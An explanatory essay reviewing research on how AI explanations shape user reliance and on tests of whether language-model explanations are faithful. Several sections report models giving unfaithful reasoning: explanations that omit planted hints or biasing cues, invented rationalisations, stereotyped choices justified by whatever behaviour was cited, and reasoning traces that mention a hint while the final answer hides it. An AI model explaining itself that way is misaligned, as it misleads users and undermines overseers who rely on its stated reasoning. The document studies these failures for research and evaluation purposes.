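Chatbots write fluent paragraphs instead of highlighting words, and many add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested both features on 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each participant answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly.

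| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the correct answers were surprising and Theta's wrong answers matched what people already believed. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

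Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale of one to seven. Explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51. These readers evidently could not tell a good justification from a bad one. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% to 28%.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore seems to have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. The researchers used contradictions that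 had arisen naturally, so the rates for contradictory and consistent explanations come from different questions.

The benefit of sources is harder to explain, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants clicked on a link in only 26% of the cases that had one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't.

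These sources were real and relevant, but users can't count on that. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. Linking each claim to its evidence may not be enough to change users' behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) studied an interface that does this for questions about research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the AI than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

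If people behaved as they did in Kim's experiment, explanations with sources would produce more correct decisions than sources alone whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Kim's table therefore does not show that chatbots should drop their explanations and keep only the links. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, removing the explanations would prevent about 0.4 wrong acceptances per 100 answers but cause about six wrong rejections. Removing them would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

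### Exam problems too hard to check

People in Kim's study could sometimes work out the answer or look it up. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied what explanations do when users can't do either. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants could follow an argument but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

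Each person saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer and the reasoning trace, the long text that the model (DeepSeek R1) generated while working on the problem
- the answer and a summary of the trace, similar to what most leading chatbots display
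- the answer and a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against it

The paper's main measure is the false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

**false trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted**

The table gives the results, with d′ calculated from the two acceptance rates.

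| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | False trust rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

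The false trust rate is easy to misread because it depends on how often the AI is right as well as on what the user does. Someone who accepted every answer in this study would have a false trust rate of 50%, but would have a rate of 5% with an AI that is right 95% of the time. The rate can also fall because people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones, as happened with the reasoning trace.

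It is therefore better to look at acceptance of wrong answers directly. Half of the answers were right, so overall acceptance is the average of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. That gives

**wrong answers accepted = 2 × all answers accepted − right answers accepted**

The paper reports two slightly different sets of values for the last term. Putting the other set, labeled recall, into the formula gives about 54% with the answer only, 53% with the trace, 52% with the summary, 57% with the one-sided explanation and 47% with the two-sided one. All are within 1.5 percentage points of the figures in the table, so the discrepancy doesn't matter.

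Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell the difference. Their figures don't support the first claim for traces. People who saw the trace accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw nothing, and many more right ones. Their d′ was as high as that of people who saw the two-sided explanation, and both groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly. The paper also describes false trust as higher with traces and one-sided explanations than with the answer alone, but in its table false trust is highest with the answer alone among the five conditions.

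The one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, and the two-sided one reduced it by seven. Participants accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers when shown only the answer, and 45 of 96 when shown both sides. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 180 people per condition, and the study had only 25.

The paper's significance tests compare every other format with the two-sided explanation. For wrong answers, only the one-sided explanation was significantly worse (p = 0.017); the answer alone (p = 0.156) and the trace (p = 0.139) were not. A standard correction for four comparisons would require p below 0.0125, so even the one-sided result would not be significant. People with two-sided explanations also made significantly more correct judgements overall than people with the answer alone (p = 0.032). No test compares the trace with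 the answer alone, so the paper offers no statistical evidence that traces mislead people.

Perhaps the trace helped because it was messy. DeepSeek R1's traces contain second thoughts such as "But wait: Is that property always valid?", which a polished explanation leaves out. Participants said the trace helped them understand the answer 57% of the time, compared with 83% for one-sided explanations. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% of them correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. A trace that is hard to follow may be a useful warning sign, but the groups were small and nobody has tested this directly.

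### Arguments on both sides

The two-sided format is still the most promising of the five for cases where accepting a wrong answer would be harmful. Compared with the one-sided explanation, it cut acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by six. Much of this drop came from extra caution, since users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose only from 0.44 to 0.54.

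A two-sided explanation, which argues both for and against an answer, can help more when the objections to wrong answers are better than the objections to right ones, since a language model can write an objection to anything. For one problem that the AI had solved correctly, the objection was that someone might mishandle a substitution or get a sign wrong, without identifying an actual mistake. A reader who noticed this would have good reason to accept the answer, but one who didn't would have to guess between two confident paragraphs.

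Earlier studies were less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers, and found no significant gain in accuracy over explaining one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's suggestion with an alternative, such as the one the person was likely to choose. People over-relied on the AI about as much as they did when the explanation covered only its suggestion.

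The contrastive format mentions two options but includes reasons for only one. People who had already made a choice were shown why it was worse than the AI's, which may have made the explanation more persuasive. A designer who wants to reduce over-reliance should probably include arguments against the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests the effect of showing such arguments only when a user's trust is high, which would spare other users the extra reading.

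### Why explanations persuade

People take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In Kim's study, 28 participants said that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Judging human advisers this way is sensible, because someone who doesn't know a subject usually struggles to talk about it in detail. It works badly with a language model, which can produce a detailed paragraph for a right or wrong answer. When preparing their materials, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong one was.

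Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues in which people agreed to a request more often if it came with a reason, almost regardless of whether the reason made sense. The quality of the reason did matter when agreeing had larger consequences. So people may read an AI's explanation more critically when a mistake would have consequences for them.

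Even a critical reader needs to know the subject to judge an explanation. To find the error in a physics derivation, a student has to know the physics, and a student who knows it well may not need the AI. People without that knowledge judge an explanation by its fluency, length and detail, and chatbots provide plenty of all three. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their responses, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones.

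Knowing the topic doesn't always help either, because knowledgeable people may ignore the explanation. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed participants pairs of answers, one better than the other, and found that participants did not always trust the better one more. Some who felt sure of the topic dismissed or overlooked the explanations, so explanations mainly influence people who are less able to judge them.

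### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Most explanations studied in research describe how the AI weighed its inputs, which doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a long contract allows early cancellation. If checking the answer saves 24 minutes on average, as in the earlier example of a system that is wrong 5% of the time, it isn't worth spending 90 minutes reading the whole contract. But if the chatbot quotes the cancellation clause and gives its page number, the tenant can check it in two minutes, which is worthwhile. A paragraph about how such contracts usually work wouldn't help, because the tenant would still have to spend 90 minutes reading the contract to check the answer.

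The quotation proves that the clause exists, but another clause could restrict it. If the chatbot says that the contract doesn't allow early cancellation, a quotation can't easily confirm that, because the tenant would have to know that nothing else in the contract allows it.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let the user verify the answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw the AI's answer without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see how each study had turned out.

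In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake without solving the maze.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. It made no clear difference in the easy and medium mazes, presumably because people could find the exit almost as quickly as they could check the path. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace square by square, didn't help even in the hardest mazes.

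In another version, the part of the path beyond the wall was blue, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can see that it is wrong. Marking mistakes this way isn't a practical remedy, though, because a system that could mark its own mistakes could correct them instead.

Explanations are unusually easy to check in mazes because anyone can recognise a wall. In other tasks, users need some expertise to check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied experienced quiz players, who agreed on their own answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped them abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Players can compare a cited clue with what they know, but a general claim of expertise is much harder to check. Even these players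 trusted explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

### Whether users notice an untrue explanation

Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the model "largely irrelevant" to the quality of a decision. They are right about explanations that users can check. If the cancellation clause is in the contract, it doesn't matter to the tenant how the chatbot found it, or whether the chatbot added the quotation after reaching its answer.

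Faithfulness matters more when the user can't check the answer and has only the model's reasons to go on. Many people assume those reasons are genuine. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this.

Papenmeier and colleagues tested whether people can detect an unfaithful explanation. Participants classified 15 tweets as offensive or not, then saw the same tweets again with verdicts from a program that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw the four words that had most influenced the verdict, and some saw four random words from the tweet. The researchers confirmed that the influential words were faithful by giving the programs only those words, which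 produced the original verdict at least 97% of the time.

The table shows the average trust that the 286 participants reported in a questionnaire.

| Program's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With the program that was 76% accurate, people trusted the random explanations significantly less than the faithful ones, but with the one that was 97% accurate, they reported the same trust in both. Perhaps frequent mistakes made them look more closely at the highlighted words.

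People's behaviour with the 97% program differed from their ratings. When it was wrong, people who had first been right switched to its verdict 36% of the time with faithful words, 17% with random words and 6% with no explanation. If these figures are right, the faithful explanation did the most harm. But the program was so accurate that it made at most about one mistake per participant, and each condition had only about 30 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results ambiguous.

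Random words are also the easiest unfaithful explanation to notice, because they often make no sense. A more dangerous explanation would highlight the insults in a tweet when the program had reacted to something else, such as a username. The researchers did not test explanations like this, but said they should be tested.

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) had a language model give false reasons for its answers. People trusted those responses less when they ranked several side by side. According to Palod and colleagues, however, people who saw the responses one at a time rated them as equally trustworthy. Chatbot users nearly always see one explanation at a time, so the second result is closer to everyday use.

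A sensible explanation that a model made up after answering can read exactly like the actual reason for its answer, so distinguishing the two requires testing the model.

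## How the faithfulness of an explanation is tested

Researchers test an explanation of a language model's answer by working out what it implies about the model's behaviour, then checking whether the model behaves that way. They do this because nobody can look up the real reason for the answer and compare it with the stated one. There are five main kinds of test, and most require only the ability to run the model many times.

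### Removing the stated reasons

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations that point to parts of the input, such as highlighted words or a list of patient measurements. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its original answer when it sees the full input x, and let r be the parts that the explanation cites. Then

**comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)**

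**sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)**

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the answer's probability when the tester removes the parts of the input that the explanation cites. It should be large, because the answer should become less likely without the real reasons for it. Sufficiency is the fall when the model sees only the cited parts. It should be close to zero so, confusingly, a low score is better.

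Suppose hospital software suggests 500 mg of an antibiotic with a probability of 0.90, and a note beside the suggestion cites the patient's kidney result and age. A tester blanks out those two fields and runs the software again, then restores them, blanks out everything else and runs it once more. The tester repeats both tests with the name of the ward, which the note doesn't mention.

| Fields | Probability of 500 mg without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
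|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney result and age (cited) | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Ward (not cited) | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The stated reasons have little effect on the software's suggestion. Without them, it is almost as likely to suggest 500 mg, and if given only those reasons, it would usually suggest a different dose. The ward's name alone is nearly enough to produce the same suggestion, so the software has probably learned the ward's usual dose. A hospital could discover this before buying the software by running the test on a few hundred old cases.

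Removing almost any words can change a model's output, so DeYoung and colleagues compared each method of choosing words with choosing them at random. The table shows their results for a model that judged whether film reviews were positive. They removed or kept between 1% and 50% of the words and averaged the scores. The last column shows how well the chosen words matched those people had marked as evidence, where 1 is a perfect match.

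| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, which alters the input many times and records the effect | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Attention, the weight the model gives each word internally | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| At random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention highlighted the words that looked most sensible to people, but the words LIME highlighted had more effect on the model's output. A buyer who chose the method with the more reasonable-looking highlights would have chosen the less faithful one.

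A written explanation doesn't list words that can be deleted from the input to test it. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead built a new input from the explanation. In one task, a model had to say which of two sentences contradicted common sense, and explain why. The researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation and asked again. If the explanation contained the model's reasons, its choice should have stayed the same, but it changed in 23% to 40% of cases, depending on the model.

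Removal tests suit simple classifiers better than chatbots. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may use its general knowledge to fill in what was removed.

### Changing the input until the answer changes

In a counterfactual test, the tester makes a small change to the input. If the answer changes, the tester checks whether the new explanation mentions the change to the input.

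Atanasova and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations were faithful by inserting words into its input. In one example, the model had to decide whether a description of a man in a black suit supported the statement "A tall person in a suit", contradicted it or did neither. It answered "neither", since the description didn't give his height. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is right, because the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

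They tried up to 32 insertions on each input. These are the results for the model that did worst on each task:

| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those where the explanation left it out | Failures as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two statements | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| Finding the senseless sentence | 62% | 84% | 52% |
| Common-sense questions | 67% | 88% | 59% |

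The paper's headline range of 37% to 59% comes from the last column, which combines how easily an insertion changes the answer with how often the explanation omits it. The middle column is more relevant to someone reading explanations. Its figures still aren't the failure rate for ordinary explanations, because the researchers searched for failures and counted an input as failing if they found one. The models were also versions of T5, a small language model that predates ChatGPT. The method is still in use, and *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) applies it with 20 GPT-written insertions per input.

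A tester can also change something the explanation does cite and check whether the answer changes. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used this test to look for social stereotypes. In one story, a Black man asked about prices while a White woman fidgeted with her pockets, and GPT-3.5 was asked which of them was trying to buy drugs. It chose the man and cited his question about prices. When the researchers swapped the two behaviours, it chose the man again and cited his fidgeting. Either explanation might seem plausible on its own, but together they show that the behaviour didn't decide the answer.

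### Editing the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Although the reasoning comes first, it may not produce the answer. The answer may already be determined before the model writes the reasoning, in which case it would be the same whatever the reasoning contained.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on an Anthropic model by editing the reasoning and having the model answer from the edited version. They made four kinds of edit:

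- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn. If the model gives the same answer with little or none of the reasoning, the rest probably had no effect.
- They inserted an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the model is using its reasoning, the error should often change the answer.
- They had another model paraphrase the reasoning. Here accuracy should stay the same, because a drop would suggest that the exact wording carried information readers can't see.
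- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If the dots raised accuracy as much as the reasoning did, the benefit would come from extra computing time instead of the stated steps.

In one question, 30% of an imaginary population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. Asked what share of the population had at least four, the model correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, found that this wasn't one of the options and chose 4.67%, so the reasoning clearly affected its answer.

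On other questions it hardly mattered. The last two columns of the table show how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers made the edit.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer changed after a cut | Answer changed after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
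| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model could answer the science questions without reasoning, so the reasoning it wrote made almost no difference to its answers. Larger models can answer more questions this way. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may be the better choice when faithful reasoning is important. That choice would rarely suit a hospital, because the smaller model would be less accurate.

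Neither of the other edits revealed a problem. Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, and the dots did not improve it.

Reasoning can accurately describe how the model reached an answer even if it had no effect on that answer, so failing this test is a reason to doubt the reasoning but doesn't prove it false. The results are also old. The reasoning in this study averaged four sentences, while recent models often write thousands of words of reasoning on problems they could not solve without it.

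### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the researchers know one cause of the answer because they put it there. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue pointing to a particular option, usually a wrong one. They keep the cases where the model switched to that option, and calculate

**disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers**

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 tasks. The prompts contained either an answer suggested by the user or worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). These cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Only one of the 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue mentioned the cue.

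Some of the other explanations were inventive. Claude normally judged the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" plausible, because "the eighteen" refers to football's 18-yard box. After seeing examples in which the answer was always (A), it judged the sentence implausible and explained that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or golf.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training made a model exploit hints more often, it still disclosed them in less than 2% of cases.

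Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. Five of the six kinds changed 10,276 answers in total. This count excludes the sixth kind, which only moved the target option to the top of the list and rarely had any effect. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning disclosed the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
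|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question gave this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The hints most like ordinary conversation had the lowest rates. For example, a doctor might easily write that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia, while few users paste in a stolen answer key.

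The overall rate was 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

These figures are much higher than one in 426, and reasoning models probably do disclose more than GPT-3.5 did, but the figures are poor evidence of progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as disclosure, and that the model may have been updated between the studies. A 36-point difference between an old model and a new one could therefore also come from differences in method.

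Researchers also disagree about what counts as disclosure. Young's judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, so a passing mention was not enough. The judge in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) accepts any sign that the model was aware of a suggested answer, such as choosing an option because "it seems to be the expected answer".

Even with an agreed definition, the disclosure rate doesn't show how often a reader will encounter an undisclosed influence, because it leaves out how often hints change answers. Hints changed about 22% of Seed-1.6-Flash's answers and 45% of those from Qwen3.5-27B, which had a disclosure rate of 68.3%. Multiplying each model's figure by the share of those changes it didn't disclose gives an undisclosed influence on about 14% of hinted questions for both. Qwen's much higher disclosure rate would therefore make little difference to someone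 relying on its explanations.

Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Young searched both for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero, so someone who read only its answers would not have learned about the hints. Young concludes that models suppress the information, but the gap could also arise because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it.

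All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. He cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so the rates in the table may be far too high for correct hints.

### Hint tests on newer models

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint tests are becoming less useful because the strongest models seldom switch their answers in response to misleading hints, which leaves few cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

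This may be true of the leading commercial models, but hints still influence many others. DeepSeek-R1 answered 87% of Young's questions correctly without a hint, yet hints changed 41% of its answers.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the effect of hints on three small recent models more precisely. They asked each question hundreds of times, with and without a line saying that a professor, a friend or "my dog" thought a certain option was right. If p is the probability of that option without the hint and p′ the probability with it, their results fit

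**log[p′ ÷ (1 − p′)] = log[p ÷ (1 − p)] + Δ**

where Δ is the strength of the hint. For a given source, Δ was on average about the same whether the model had first thought the option likely or unlikely. With a Δ of 1, an option's probability would rise from 20% to 40%, or from 50% to 73%. A test that asks each question only once can easily miss a shift like this.

The professor's hints had the strongest effect, and the dog's worked about as well as the friend's. In two of the models, hints made the suggested option more likely even when the prompt said their source was never right.

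Guo and colleagues measured influence, not whether the models disclosed it, but some of the reasoning they quote does disclose it. Qwen 3.5 2B, for example, wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition," and a user who read that would know to ignore the answer.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in other cases. If the software's explanation for lowering a dose is the patient's age, a doctor should be able to predict a higher dose for a younger patient with the same test results.

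*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) sets two requirements for an explanation. It should be precise, meaning that the predictions people draw from it are right, and it should generalise, meaning that it lets them predict the model's answers to other inputs. Predictions can be right without the explanation, so newer studies measure how much it changes their accuracy. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new one. It then predicts again after reading the model's explanation of its answer to the first question.

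Mayne and colleagues turned the improvement into a score:

**normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)**

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%, which means the explanations prevented a third of the errors.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have since been superseded. Most were yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and each new question changed at most two details. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 36.5%.

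However, a sensible explanation might help even if it doesn't report the model's own reasons. To check this, the researchers substituted explanations from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
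| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than those from other models, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack. That seems right, but the advantage is small. Another model's guess gave about 90% of the benefit, so a high score mostly shows that the model's decisions are predictable to other models.

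The average also includes some bad failures. In about 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations of such moral choices were the least useful for prediction, with an average score of 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes.

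Mayne's predictors were all language models, which may read explanations more carefully than a busy doctor would. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human participants as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Being able to predict a system's output helps users calibrate their trust, because a doctor who knows that the software always lowers the dose for older patients can watch for those who shouldn't have it lowered.

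### What a tester needs

None of the five tests requires access to a model's internal workings, but some need more than an ordinary chat window offers.

| Test | What the tester changes | What counts as failure | Access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The parts of the input that the explanation cites | The answer stays likely without them, or becomes unlikely with only them | Not needed, but the tester needs the answer's probability or many repeated runs |
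| Counterfactual | Any part of the input, until the answer changes | The new explanation doesn't mention the change | Not needed |
| Edited reasoning | The model's written reasoning | The answer survives cuts and errors, or accuracy falls after a paraphrase | Not needed, but the model must be able to continue from edited reasoning |
| Hint | A cue added to the question | The answer follows the cue and the reasoning doesn't mention it | Not needed, but the tester must be able to read the full reasoning |
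| Prediction | The question, and whether the predictor sees the explanation | Predictions are no better with the explanation | Not needed |

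## Whether faithfulness tests can be relied on

All five tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, because researchers seldom know how the model reached its answer. This also makes the tests hard to check, since measuring how often a test is wrong requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the existing metrics as stand-ins for faithfulness and doesn't claim that any of them is valid.

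Prediction tests partly avoid the problem, since anyone can check whether a prediction came true. But they measure how informative an explanation is. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations taken from another model were nearly as informative as the model's own.

Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that the usual tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together. Outputs can fit together even when the explanation is false. Suppose hospital software chooses doses by ward, and every patient on the kidney ward has poor kidney function. Notes explaining each dose by kidney function would fit every dose on that ward, even though the software never used the kidney results.

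CC-SHAP, an alternative test, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. If software used a patient's ward to choose a drug dose but used the kidney result to write the explanation, the contributions would differ. A match still wouldn't prove that the explanation gives the real reason for the answer.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

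In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions that faithfulness tests rely on. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of them holds for language models.

| Assumption | What it means | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | One model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice |
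| Prediction | A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | A change that people would ignore, such as a missing comma, can change the answer |
| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | The model may ignore the input and answer from what it memorised in training |

Testers can account for varying answers by running each question many times, and for sensitivity to wording by comparing the effect of a meaningful edit with that of a trivial one. This requires more runs, but the test can still be useful.

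Memorised knowledge is a harder problem for these tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which models still judged a text to be positive or negative after researchers had removed every word that expressed a feeling. They accept that this can count against an explanation that cited those words, since the model evidently didn't need them. However, the model may have used the words when they were there and relied on something else, such as memorised knowledge, when they weren't.

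The assumption of independence causes similar mistakes. Suppose the software lowers the dose if a patient is over 80 or has weak kidneys, and one patient meets both conditions. A note that cites only the kidneys gives a real reason, but it fails the removal test because the software would still lower the dose without the kidney result.

These objections show that a test can go wrong, but not how often. To measure that, researchers need cases where they know the model's reasons, or at least have good evidence about them.

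### Models with known reasons

In an early check of this kind, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a model's answer. When they replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, some of the methods still highlighted much the same parts. Those highlights couldn't have depended much on what the model had learned.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, adapted the idea to written explanations by giving models false beliefs. They made one copy of a model believe that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for one copy and an unfaithful one for the other. The researchers scored each faithfulness test by

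**diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher ÷ all pairs**

A test that scored explanations at random would get 0.5. The table covers four tasks and two models, so each test of written reasoning has eight results.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Inserting an error | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
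| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable test. It scored above 0.5 in all eight results, though significantly so in only five, and even at its best it ranked four pairs in ten in the wrong order. CC-SHAP has a slightly higher average only because of one score of 0.94, which comes from a task where the model doesn't seem to have properly adopted the false beliefs.

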